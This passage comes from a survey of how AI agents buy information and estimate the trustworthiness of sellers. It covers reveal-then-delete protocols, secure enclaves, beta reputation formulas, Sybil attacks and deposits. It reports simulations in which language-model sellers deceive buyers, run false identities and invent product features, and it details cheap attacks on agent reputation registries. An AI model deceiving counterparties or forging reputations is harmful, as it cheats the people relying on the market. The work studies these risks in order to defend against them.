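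The agent must also keep all the information it buys. In a simpler version, each purchase informs only the next decision up, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a choice of meal to show why this fails. Of the agent's three options, boiled legumes are best, rice is less healthy and raw legumes are toxic. The first round of offers contains the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and the second contains the fact that boiling removes the toxins.

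In the simpler version, the agent uses the fact about boiling only to decide which of the first two facts to buy. It no longer has that fact when it chooses the meal, so the best it can do is learn that legumes are toxic and eat the rice. Under the full protocol, it still knows about boiling, so it eats the boiled legumes. The simpler version fails even if all three facts are free.

The paper proves that an ideal reasoner who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can't expect to do better with any other protocol in which each decision uses only the offers under consideration and the information already bought to help make it. It also shows that the final decision isn't always the best one given everything on the market, because an agent may sensibly leave a useful fact unbought if it costs too much.

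The proof is about a reasoner with correct probabilities, which language models don't have. The two researchers built a working server for the protocol but report no experiments with it. The protocol also can't make anyone offer the missing context. If only the seller has the repair record and profits from hiding it, asking the market again won't help.

Their related scheme for training AI models has another weakness. It pays each contributor according to how much their information improves the final decision. In their example, a contributor has a true and useful claim, but someone else can cheaply cast doubt on it and answering the doubt would cost 100, so the contributor does better by not making the claim. The same could happen in a market where doubts are cheap to raise but expensive to settle.

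### Making an agent forget

Inspection before payment works only if the agent forgets what it doesn't buy. Deletion is easy, because a language model doesn't learn permanently from the text it reads while working and has no memory of a passage once the program deletes it. It is much harder to assure the seller that nobody kept a copy in a log, a backup or a note to another agent. In the Information Bazaar, the marketplace controls the buyers' agents and enforces the deletion, so sellers have to trust the marketplace. If the buyer's own agent provider ran the agent, sellers would have to trust a company that works for the buyer.

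Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which program is running inside. Before sending a report, a garage could check that the program is one known to delete whatever it rejects. Someone must still have examined the program, because an attestation doesn't show that the code is free of leaks. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that running a language model this way on recent Nvidia chips slows it by less than 7%. It also notes that researchers have broken into such environments by observing the timing of operations and patterns of memory access.

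Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the buyer's and seller's agents both negotiate inside such an environment. If they agree, it releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller, and otherwise it deletes the whole session. To make theft harder, the secret can be split among machines from several providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each of them has an independent probability *p* of getting caught and would then lose an amount *C*. Stealing the secret doesn't pay as long as it is worth no more than

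*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *C* is a million euros, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to a million euros. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to 21 million. A 100-euro inspection report is far below both limits, but a provider that handles 20,000 of them could steal two million euros' worth, twice the single-provider limit.

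The seller's agent also has to respond sensibly to evidence that an environment is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models represent inventors in 2,000 simulated negotiations and scored how much of the invention they revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said the environment wasn't secure. A bare claim that it was secure raised the average to 0.45, and a successful attestation raised it only to 0.47. A failed attestation lowered it to 0.09. Models varied a lot. After a successful attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much as it did after the bare claim, while GPT-4o revealed far less. The attestations were simulated, but the agents had no way to detect this. It would be safer to have ordinary code check the attestation before the agent receives the secret.

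Another approach is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A garage could use one to prove that a registered inspector signed the report this week, but not that the inspector looked carefully. Such a proof would rule out the eight-month-old report that the mandate failed to exclude.

Stephenson and colleagues add that buyers must know which properties to ask about. In their example, a seller proves that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and a buyer who expects a forklift receives an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, merely learning that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme.

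Even perfect forgetting wouldn't protect the inspector of the used car. Suppose the agent reads the report before deciding whether to pay 100 euros for it. If the inspector found a defect, the report saves the principal 3,000 euros, so the agent buys it. If the car is sound, the report changes nothing, because the principal was going to buy the car anyway. The agent therefore rejects the report and forgets it. But the principal can see that the agent rejected it, and can conclude without paying that the car is sound.

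The inspector would be paid for only three reports in ten, and would have to charge about 333 euros to earn as much as before. They would also have a reason to invent defects. When the answer is just a yes or a no, the agent should commit to paying before it sees the verdict, based on the report's average value of 900 euros. It can still look at something less revealing first, such as the list of checks the inspector carried out.

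## Estimating the probability that a counterparty is honest

The inspection report is worth 900 euros only if the inspector is honest and accurate. An agent therefore needs a *trust estimate*, the probability that a counterparty will do what it promised in this deal. It can base this on its own past deals or on a *reputation system*, a shared record of how buyers and sellers have behaved.

### From a record to a probability

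The simplest estimate is the share of past deals that went well. But that share is 100% for a garage with one good deal, and a garage with no deals doesn't have one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a rule that avoids both problems. After *r* good deals and *s* bad ones, the estimate is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

To derive it, suppose the garage keeps each promise with the same unknown probability *q*, and the agent starts out treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given *q*, the probability of the garage's record is *q*^*r* × (1 − *q*)^*s*. After seeing the record, the agent should find each value of *q* plausible in proportion to that number, which gives a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. The estimate for the next deal is the average of *q*, weighted by plausibility:

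∫ *q*^(*r*+1) (1 − *q*)^*s* d*q* / ∫ *q*^*r* (1 − *q*)^*s* d*q*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The integral of *q*^*a* (1 − *q*)^*b* from 0 to 1 is *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!. Substituting this into both integrals and cancelling leaves (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2), which is the garage's share of good deals if we add one good deal and one bad one to its record.

A garage with 8 good deals and 2 bad ones gets an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer with a single good deal gets 2/3, or 0.67, which is nearly as high but far less certain. There is a 90% chance that the true probability is between 0.53 and 0.92 for the established garage, and between 0.22 and 0.97 for the newcomer.

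This uncertainty matters only if more purchases will follow, because the expected gain from a single purchase depends on the estimate alone. One bad deal would lower the agent's estimate for the newcomer from 0.67 to 0.50, but its estimate for the established garage only from 0.75 to 0.69. The agent therefore learns more from a small trial purchase with the newcomer.

The rule gives a stranger an estimate of 0.5, which is too high in a market where most newcomers are dishonest. If only one newcomer in ten is honest, the agent could use (*r* + 0.2) / (*r* + *s* + 2) instead. A stranger then starts at 0.1, and one good deal raises the estimate to 0.4.

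### Old and second-hand evidence

A garage may get worse when its best mechanic leaves, so recent deals should count for more. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of every earlier deal by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new deal arrives. With a factor of 0.8, a garage with eight good deals followed by two bad ones gets an estimate of 0.57, and a garage with two bad deals followed by eight good ones gets 0.80. However, a long good record also counts for less. At this factor, the weights of past deals never add up to more than 5, so a garage with only good deals can't get above 6/7, or about 0.86.

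These weights depend on how many deals came later, not on how long ago a deal happened, so a garage that closed for three years would keep its score. In Sierra and Debenham's model (*An Information-Based model for Trust*, 2005), beliefs instead drift back towards ignorance as time passes. In their example, someone who stops buying from a butcher gradually becomes less sure of getting the best meat there.

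Reports from other buyers should count for less than the agent's own experience. Suppose another buyer reports *r* good and *s* bad deals with the garage, and the agent has recorded *R* good and *S* bad deals with that buyer. Jøsang and Ismail's method counts the report as

2*Rr* / ((*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*)

good deals, and the same expression with *s* in place of *r* on top gives the number of bad ones. If both records are 8 good and 2 bad, the report counts as only 2 good deals and half a bad one. The resulting estimate is 0.67 instead of 0.75. A report from a buyer with no record counts for nothing.

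The method assumes that someone who keeps promises also gives honest ratings, but a reliable garage may still lie about a competitor. It also assumes that reports are independent, so if two buyers report the same ten deals, the agent will count each deal twice.

### How much trust a deal needs

Suppose a dishonest vendor always reports "sound" without looking at the car. The principal then buys the car, as they would have done without a report, so the report is worthless. If the vendor is honest with probability *p*, the report is worth 900*p* euros on average. If the report costs 100 euros, it is worth buying when *p* is above 100/900, or about 0.11.

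A dishonest vendor might also exploit the query, for example by telling the car's owner that a buyer is keen enough to pay for an inspection. Suppose the owner then holds out for another 150 euros. The principal now gains 800 euros if the vendor is honest and loses 250 if not. In general, a deal that gains *G* with an honest counterparty and loses *L* with a dishonest one is worth making if *p*, the probability that the counterparty is honest, is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). Here the threshold is 250/1,050, or about 0.24.

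The threshold rises further if a false report can lead the principal to make a bad purchase. If the car has a 0.5 probability of a defect instead of 0.3, buying it without a report would lose 500 euros on average, so the principal wouldn't buy it. An honest report is then worth 1,000 euros, but a false one costs the principal 500 euros on average, on top of the fee.

| Situation | Gain if honest | Loss if dishonest | Trust needed |
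|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest vendor fabricates the report | €800 | €100 | 0.11 |
| Dishonest vendor also tips off the car's owner | €800 | €250 | 0.24 |
| Dishonest vendor only fabricates the report, but the car is more likely to be defective | €900 | €600 | 0.40 |

The same garage at the same price can therefore be trustworthy enough for one buyer but not for another. A fixed rule such as "only buy from sellers above 0.8" would exclude the garage with 8 good deals and 2 bad ones, even though buying its report would make the principal with the 0.3-probability car 575 euros better off on average.

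### When the buyer never learns the truth

These estimates assume that the agent can tell good deals from bad ones. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which buyers see a seller's reputation and advertised quality before they buy and the true quality afterwards. But someone who buys a report may never learn whether it was true, unlike someone who buys an engine belt, who will find out whether it fits.

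Seven in ten cars are sound, so a garage that reports "sound" for every car without looking is right for seven of its ten clients. If only one of the three defects shows up before the clients leave their ratings, the garage gets 9 good ratings and 1 bad one. The beta rule then gives it 0.83, more than it gives the established garage.

An honest garage may do no better. It fails three of the ten cars, and because those clients don't buy, they never find out whether the garage was right. They may even feel they paid 100 euros for nothing.

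The rule counts correct reports, but a correct "sound" report is no evidence of honesty, because an honest garage and a fabricating one would both have written it. Evidence comes from defective cars, since only the honest garage would fail them. A reputation system could therefore test a garage by sending in a car with a known defect. Jøsang and Ismail mention an early example of this approach, a Consumer Reports service that rated online shops from its staff's test purchases.

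Suppose an honest garage finds 80% of defects, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that a given garage is honest. If the garage misses one planted defect, that probability falls to 0.17, and after a second miss it falls to 0.04. A garage that fails cars at random would sometimes pass this test, so the system should also send in cars without defects.

Ordinary ratings are much less informative about honesty. Buyers who rate a report on the day it arrives can judge only whether it was prompt, clear and convincing, so a well-written fabrication may be rated higher than a careful but clumsy report. Ratings also depend on how people expect to be rated in return. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research on eBay in which nearly all ratings were positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also strongly correlated, which suggests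 that they returned favours and retaliated.

Like a human rater, a language model that can't inspect the item for sale can only grade how convincing a report about it is. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that learns how far to believe an agent's stated confidence. If an agent keeps claiming to be 90% sure but the quality of its reasoning varies, the system discounts its later confidence claims, with a separate correction for each agent and field. Another language model scores the reasoning, so the corrections have the same limitation.

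### Is trust more than a probability?

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a single number. They point out that a father worried that a boy will harm his daughter asks what the boy is like, not how probable the harm is. In their account, trusting someone with a task means believing that the person is able to do it, intends to do it and will persist, and that circumstances will allow it. They multiply the strengths of these beliefs to get a degree of trust, but argue that the product alone doesn't determine what to do.

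Suppose one garage is certainly honest but finds only 60% of defects, while another would find every defect but has a 0.4 probability of fabricating the report. With the original car, a report from either garage is worth 540 euros. The right precaution might be a better diagnostic device for the first garage and a penalty for false reports for the second. If it raises the first garage's detection rate, or the second's probability of honesty, from 60% to 90%, it adds 270 euros to the value of the report. The wrong precaution adds nothing, because a penalty doesn't help an honest garage find more defects and a fabricator won't use the device.

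A third garage could have honest and capable staff but only ten minutes to look at the car. In that case, the best remedy is to ask the owner for an hour.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that business has no need for the notion of trust, which he reserved for family, friends and lovers. He gave the example of a London bank that lent £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner after a telephone call, with no contract. The sociologist James Coleman had called this trust, while also explaining it as a bet with good odds. Williamson replied that the bet fully explains the loan, because the bank knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospects of future business. In his view, saying the bank trusted the shipowner is "redundant at best and can be misleading", because it suggests some motive other than calculation.

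Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts this criticism of defining trust as a calculated risk and proposes another definition. To trust someone is to rely on their commitment, and a person can decide to do so for calculated reasons. By this definition, the bank trusted the shipowner if it lent the money because he gave his word, but made a bet if it lent only because repayment was in his interest. Cohen notes that the two would look the same to an outsider. The distinction may matter to the banker, but it wouldn't change what a software agent should pay for an inspection report.

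Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection affects what the agent should do, and Williamson's position is compatible with it. As Cohen quotes him, calculating parties also take cost-effective steps to reduce their risks. They can't choose those steps without knowing whether the danger is incompetence or ill will. The agent can therefore work entirely with probabilities, as Williamson would want, as long as it keeps the separate probabilities of competence and goodwill as well as their product.

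Hazard and Singh, in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, measure trustworthiness by patience. Someone who is indifferent between $90 today and $100 tomorrow has a discount factor of 0.90 per day, and a higher factor means that future business is worth more to them. They prove that, under their assumptions, any single-number measure of trustworthiness is equivalent to this factor. It explains why a shop for local residents may sell better goods than a tourist trap. But the factor covers only motives, and a patient mechanic can still miss a cracked gearbox through lack of skill.

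### Separate estimates for tasks and motives

The simplest way to separate competence from other factors is to keep a separate record for each kind of task. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested how much this helps, using published results for 14 software agents on 168 tasks that involved seven apps. The agents were built on older models such as GPT-4o. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. Sending every task to the best all-round agent gave an average score of 0.743, while sending each task to the best agent for its app gave 0.784.

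Even this small gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best agent for each app from the same results they scored it on. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010. But the agents were fairly similar, and those that did well with one app tended to do well with others. Separate records should help more in a market with specialists, such as one garage that knows engines and another that knows electronics.

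Keeping a separate record for each skill also leaves less evidence for each estimate. Suppose a garage was right about 36 of 40 engines and one of two gearboxes. Its gearbox record alone gives an estimate of 0.50 for gearboxes, while pooling everything gives 0.88. Xia and Wang compromise by counting results from related tasks at a reduced weight. With a weight of 0.1, the engines count as 3.6 successes in 4 attempts, and the gearbox estimate becomes 4.6/6, or 0.77. In a simulation with very different agents and one result per skill, the loss from choosing the wrong agent fell from 0.176 to 0.107 with this kind of weighting.

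But borrowing can also be exploited. If a garage has never inspected a gearbox, its gearbox estimate comes entirely from its engine inspections, and their reduced weight cancels out of the calculation. A single successful engine inspection would then give it a perfect score for gearboxes. Xia and Wang tested this on their data by adding an invented agent with one fabricated success in note-taking and no record in phone tasks. The agent won the phone tasks, and the loss in quality rose from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

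Only one of the four defences tested prevented this loss. It barred borrowing results from other tasks for any agent that had none in the task itself. An attacker could get around this rule by attempting the task and failing once, but it then needed 64 perfect results in note-taking to win the phone tasks. After two failures, 64 were not enough.

The starting counts in the beta rule would also weaken the attack, because the borrowed results would no longer be the only evidence. One success at a weight of 0.1 would raise the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.52, and 24 successes at that weight would raise it to 0.77. The attack would still be possible but would take much more work.

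These records address only part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection. Xia and Wang measured what agents could do, using a program to check every result. They point out that services like summarising and translation can't be checked this way and can only be rated subjectively.

To estimate motive, an agent would need to separate deals by how tempting it was to cheat. Sierra and Debenham's model allows for this, since a buyer may trust the same seller with a cheap contract but not an expensive one. An agent could also check whether a garage's mistakes tend to favour the car's owner or the buyer. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either, the probability of six in a row favouring the owner would be 1 in 64. But the agent has to know about the mistakes, and buyers rarely discover that a car they turned down was sound.

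### How well language models judge their counterparties

Strong language models are good at judging from past behaviour whom to rely on. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could use a history of interactions to pick the reliable peer out of four. Most did so more than 90% of the time on a standard set of exam questions. On much harder science questions, models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen models managed 40 to 52.5%. Random guessing would score 25%.

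Acting on an estimate of honesty is a separate skill from making one. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a survival game in which each agent solved one part of a password. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, but if no agent submitted a password, it eliminated one at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth.

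When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60 to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. In the games with an unreliable teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Almost all their deaths happened because nobody submitted a password.

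The models also didn't weigh failures as the beta rule would. The rule gives the same estimate after two failures whether or not they are consecutive, and if it discounts older evidence, recent failures lower the estimate more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. Two consecutive failures may indicate a lasting fault, so some extra suspicion is reasonable. But Opus still aimed 55% of its checks in games 9 to 11 at the teammate that had failed in games 1 and 2, after it had been correct in at least six straight games.

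The most detailed evidence comes from Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026). They wrote 324 scenarios with three decisions each, and stated the probabilities and costs so that they could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time, and the other six models did so between 80.9% and 93.2% of the time.

Most models changed their behaviour after new evidence but often chose the wrong precaution. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even stronger guarantee after a failure.

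Some models also paid to test a partner when the test wasn't worth the fee. Sonnet did so in 29 of 32 such scenarios, Gemini in 26 and Sol in none. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision.

Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, accepting a slightly higher cost in the first round lowered the total cost by revealing how reliable a partner was. In one, using a single adviser's route cost 1.860 on average and using two advisers' routes cost 1.837, but only the single route would show whether that adviser was reliable. Knowing this reduced the total cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sol made the better choice in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

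In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability of each state their partner could be in, but the models still made mistakes. GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones, while Haiku corrected six and made five, compared with their decisions on the same histories without these probabilities. It would probably be safer to let ordinary code compare *p* with *L* / (*G* + *L*) and use the language model for what code can't do, such as reading a garage's old reports to judge whether a missed defect looks like carelessness or fraud.

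## Keeping reputation reliable when identities are cheap

A trust estimate is only as reliable as the record it is based on. A dishonest seller can add false ratings to its record, build a good record and then use it to cheat buyers, or abandon a bad record and start again under another name. People did this long before software agents existed, but a program can do it faster and under thousands of names.

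### False praise

The garage with 8 good deals and 2 bad ones has a trust estimate of 0.75 under the beta rule. If its owner opens 20 accounts and reports a good deal from each, the estimate rises to 29/32, or 0.91. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which someone uses many false identities to distort a reputation system or a market. The owner could also use the accounts to file 20 false complaints against a competitor with the same record, lowering its estimate from 0.75 to 0.28.

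Researchers have measured how cheap such attacks are in a real system. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on blockchains, where anyone can list a software agent and rate other people's. It went live in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every listing and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
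|---|---|---|---|
| Listed agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers who seem to act together | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The costs are so low because one rating is usually enough. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that a single top rating lifted the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on all three blockchains, so the attacker paid only the network fee for that rating. Scores under the beta rule are harder to move, but at the same fee, the garage's 20 forged ratings would still cost only about five cents on Base. The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do it from another wallet.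 More than 98% of the ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

The figures for suspicious reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues looked for wallets that had received their first money from the same source, but a shared source doesn't prove that one person controls them. The method could also miss a forger who funded each wallet from a different source.

Jøsang and Ismail's discount for second-hand reports would stop the simplest forgeries, because it gives no weight to reports from strangers. But everyone is a stranger to an agent new to the market, so it would have to ignore honest ratings too.

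### Building a record and then cheating

A seller can also earn a good record honestly and then exploit it. Suppose the garage makes a profit of 5 euros on each report and has a discount factor of 0.9 per deal, so a euro from the next deal is worth 90 cents to it today. If buyers exclude it for cheating, it loses

5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 euros

in future profit. Cheating therefore pays if it brings in more than 45 euros at once.

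A garage can easily gain more from fabricating an inspection report than it would lose by being excluded. If it charges 100 euros and an honest inspection costs it 95, a fabricated report saves nearly all of the 95. The garage also may not get caught. In the earlier example, only one client in ten found out about a fabricated report before leaving a rating, so the expected loss from one fabrication would be only 4.50 euros. The threat of exclusion would deter this garage only if its discount factor were above about 0.995.

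A seller that plans to leave the market has no future profit to protect. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites research by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show that a better reputation can give a seller more reason to cheat. It gives the seller more to lose, but it also attracts more business, which leaves more to steal. In their main numerical example, an honest seller keeps 6% of the money it handles and a dishonest one can steal 70% of it once. Suppose reputation changes very slowly and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. A seller that handles 1,000 euros per period can then expect 600 euros in total from staying honest or 700 from stealing, so it gains 100 euros by cheating. A seller that handles 10,000 euros per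 period gains 1,000. If the discount factor is 0.95 instead, honesty is worth 1,200 euros for every 1,000 handled per period, compared with 700 from stealing, so a larger business has more reason to stay honest. These figures leave out anything the seller might earn after cheating.

Some sellers cheat only occasionally. In *The Relationship of Trust, Demand, and Utility*, Salehi-Abari and White simulated a seller that cheated after every four honest deals and a buyer that ordered more as its trust grew. They tested five ways of calculating that trust over 30 deals. With four of them, including the beta rule, the buyer kept ordering. The beta rule gives this seller a trust score of 0.78 after 30 deals, higher than the established garage's score.

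With the fifth method, called AER, the buyer stopped after about ten deals. Each time the seller cheats, AER gives less weight to later good deals and more to later bad ones. With the experiment's settings, after three betrayals a good deal counts about half as much and a bad one more than three times as much.

The beta rule is defensible here, because the seller keeps its promises 80% of the time. If every deal is worth the same, a buyer with no alternative may do well to keep buying, and AER leaves that buyer with nothing. But when Salehi-Abari and White added an honest seller, the buyer using AER moved most of its orders to that seller and did better than with any other method. The beta rule is more dangerous when deals differ in size, because the seller can be honest in four cheap deals and cheat in an expensive one.

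### Starting again under a new name

Exclusion costs the garage 45 euros only if it can't return under a new name. If a new name is free and buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, exclusion costs nothing. Under the beta rule, a newcomer starts with an estimate of 0.5, so any seller with more bad deals than good ones can improve its estimate by changing its name.

Buyers could respond by distrusting newcomers. If they start every new garage with an estimate of 0.1, as in the market where one newcomer in ten is honest, a perfect report worth 900 euros from an honest garage is worth 90 from a new one. A new garage can then charge at most 90 euros for its first report, so it loses 5 euros on that report instead of making 5. After one good deal, its estimate is 0.4 and it can charge 100 euros again. Coming back as a new garage has cost the cheat about 10 euros, much less than it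 gained from fabricating a report.

The penalty has to last longer to be effective. To deter even a fraud worth 30 euros, buyers would have to make newcomers work without profit for eleven deals. This would include honest newcomers, since nobody can tell them apart from cheats returning under new identities.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled cooperation among people who can change their names. They found that people can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first, and proved that no other arrangement in the model leads to much more cooperation. They also suggested addressing the problem by having an intermediary give each person one identifier that they can never replace.

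In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market that treated newcomers very generously. The twelve sellers and twelve buyers were all language models, and the market ran for 50 rounds. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the operator's identities fell below 0.3, the operator replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8.

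The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but the market shrank. With three false sellers, the operator earned less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, which was three quarters of all sellers, it earned 10 to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Purchase attempts fell from about ten per round to six because buyers turned down more cars. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations and false ones gradually fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

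When buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash and faced six false sellers, instructions to be sceptical reduced the operator's share of revenue by about 30% without much effect on trade. The researchers also trained a small model to spot false sellers, which raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%. During training, the model bought only 17 to 33% of the honest cars it considered, partly because a buyer could buy only one car per round and partly because a sceptical buyer rejects some honest sellers.

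### When the seller is software

Gatta and colleagues distinguish a seller's listed identity from the person or company that profits from it. ERC-8004 records only the listed identity. An owner can also sell the listing with its ratings, so a cheat could buy a good record instead of building one. Identities are easy to produce in bulk, and nearly half the agents on Ethereum were created in batches, the largest with 182 agents.

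If the same program sells under ten names, fraud under any one of them is a reason to distrust all ten. Buyers who don't know the names are connected will lower their trust in only that one.

An operator can also suddenly replace the model behind a name. The old record is then weak evidence of the new model's competence but still some evidence of the operator's honesty, which is another reason to estimate the two separately. If the operator announces the change, a buyer could count the old deals at a tenth of their weight, as Xia and Wang did with related tasks. A record of 8 good deals and 2 bad ones would then give an estimate of 0.60 instead of 0.75. If the operator doesn't announce it, the buyer may not notice until a deal goes wrong, unless secure hardware attests which program is running.

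Speed has the opposite effect, because a program that sells a thousand reports a day waits so little between deals that its discount factor per deal is much closer to 1. The discount factor of 0.995 that would keep the garage honest is realistic for such a seller. But this helps only if the seller would lose those later deals by cheating, and a program can open a new account in seconds.

### Verified identity and deposits

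A marketplace can require each seller to prove who is behind it. A ban then applies to the owner, whatever name the agent uses, and a cheated buyer knows whom to hold responsible. An honest newcomer has to pass one check and give up some privacy. This burden is small for a garage that charges 100 euros but large for someone who sells answers for a cent each, and the check shuts out honest people who lack the right documents. As Ramji and colleagues point out, a credential that identifies a provider does not show whether its work is good.

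A deposit can discourage false claims even if nobody knows who the seller is. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, sellers could back a claim about quality with a deposit, and claiming high quality required a larger one. After the purchase, a buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. The sellers exploited the market when ratings were the only safeguard. Deposits reduced the deception, even when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure.

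Unlike the buyers in that simulation, the garage's clients usually don't find out that they were cheated, so the deposit would have to be much larger. If every fabricated report were discovered, the garage would lose 45 euros in future profit, and losing a 50-euro deposit would cancel the rest of the 95 euros it gained. If only one in ten is discovered, the deposit has to be about 905 euros.

An honest garage gets its deposit back, but it can't use the money in the meantime. If it could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking up 905 euros for a month costs it 3.77 euros, which is most of its profit on the report. Gatta and colleagues find a similar problem in their model, where honest sellers put in less effort as the required deposit rises, because each sale earns them less. They suggest paying interest on deposits.

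Someone also has to decide whether a claim was false. Ramji and colleagues note that services that hold a payment until an evaluator approves the work can have a $1 minimum, a hundred times the median x402 payment.

### Trust that follows the money

Ramji and colleagues' system, Anduin, scores sellers from the public record of x402 payments instead of ratings. Suppose an agent has paid a vehicle registry $4, and another buyer has paid the same registry $8 and a garage $8. In the simplest version, the garage's score for this agent is 4, the smallest of the three payments that link them. If several chains of payments link them, the system treats the payments as pipes of different widths and calculates how much could flow from the agent to the garage.

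A forger can have its fake buyers pay its own garage any amount, because the money comes back to the forger. But those buyers also have to pay the registry to link the garage to the agent, and the forger doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a forger who pays the registry *m* dollars can't achieve a score above *m*, no matter how many identities it creates.

A test of three versions of the system used data on 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 in total. With the best version, getting a false seller to the top of every buyer's list would cost $8,259. It would cost $358 with the standard method, which counts how many similar buyers have used a seller. Each method put the new seller that a buyer chose next at the top of the list for about 23% of buyers. The protection is weaker when a forger targets a single buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but a forger could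 reach the top of its list for $291.

A new, honest garage has no score until a buyer with the right links tries it, and an agent that has never bought anything sees no scores at all. The proof also assumes the forger has never served a genuine customer. A garage that worked carefully for months and then started fabricating reports would keep its score as long as customers kept paying.

*AgentValve* uses a similar network to limit payments instead of ranking sellers. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough unused trust. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Praise releases the trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, while a complaint destroys the trust. If honest agents trust dishonest ones with 20 euros in total, the honest agents can't have more than 20 euros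 at risk at once. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. Under two policies based on global scores, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

A new seller pays a non-refundable fee to get its first link from a trusted founding member, and the link is worth as much as the fee. To sell its first 100-euro report, an honest garage would have to pay 100 euros, its profit on twenty reports.

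The network also blocks many honest payments while it is sparse. Zhang and colleagues built one from Ethereum data, with 1,055 participants, and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. Forty-four failed because all the possible routes combined didn't have enough trust. Approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents in network fees, which is too much for a one-cent purchase.

Dishonest buyers can destroy trust between honest agents by making false complaints. If paths are limited to eight links, these buyers can destroy at most seven euros of trust for every euro they pay to honest sellers.

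The limit applies to losses at any one moment, so it doesn't cap total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fabricated report before the feedback deadline, the system releases the trust and the garage can cheat again.

### Penalties when nobody learns the truth

A marketplace's only evidence about sellers may be complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). They simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and competed for customers. Under competitive pressure, the models made up product features in 63 to 80% of listings, even though they had been told to be honest.

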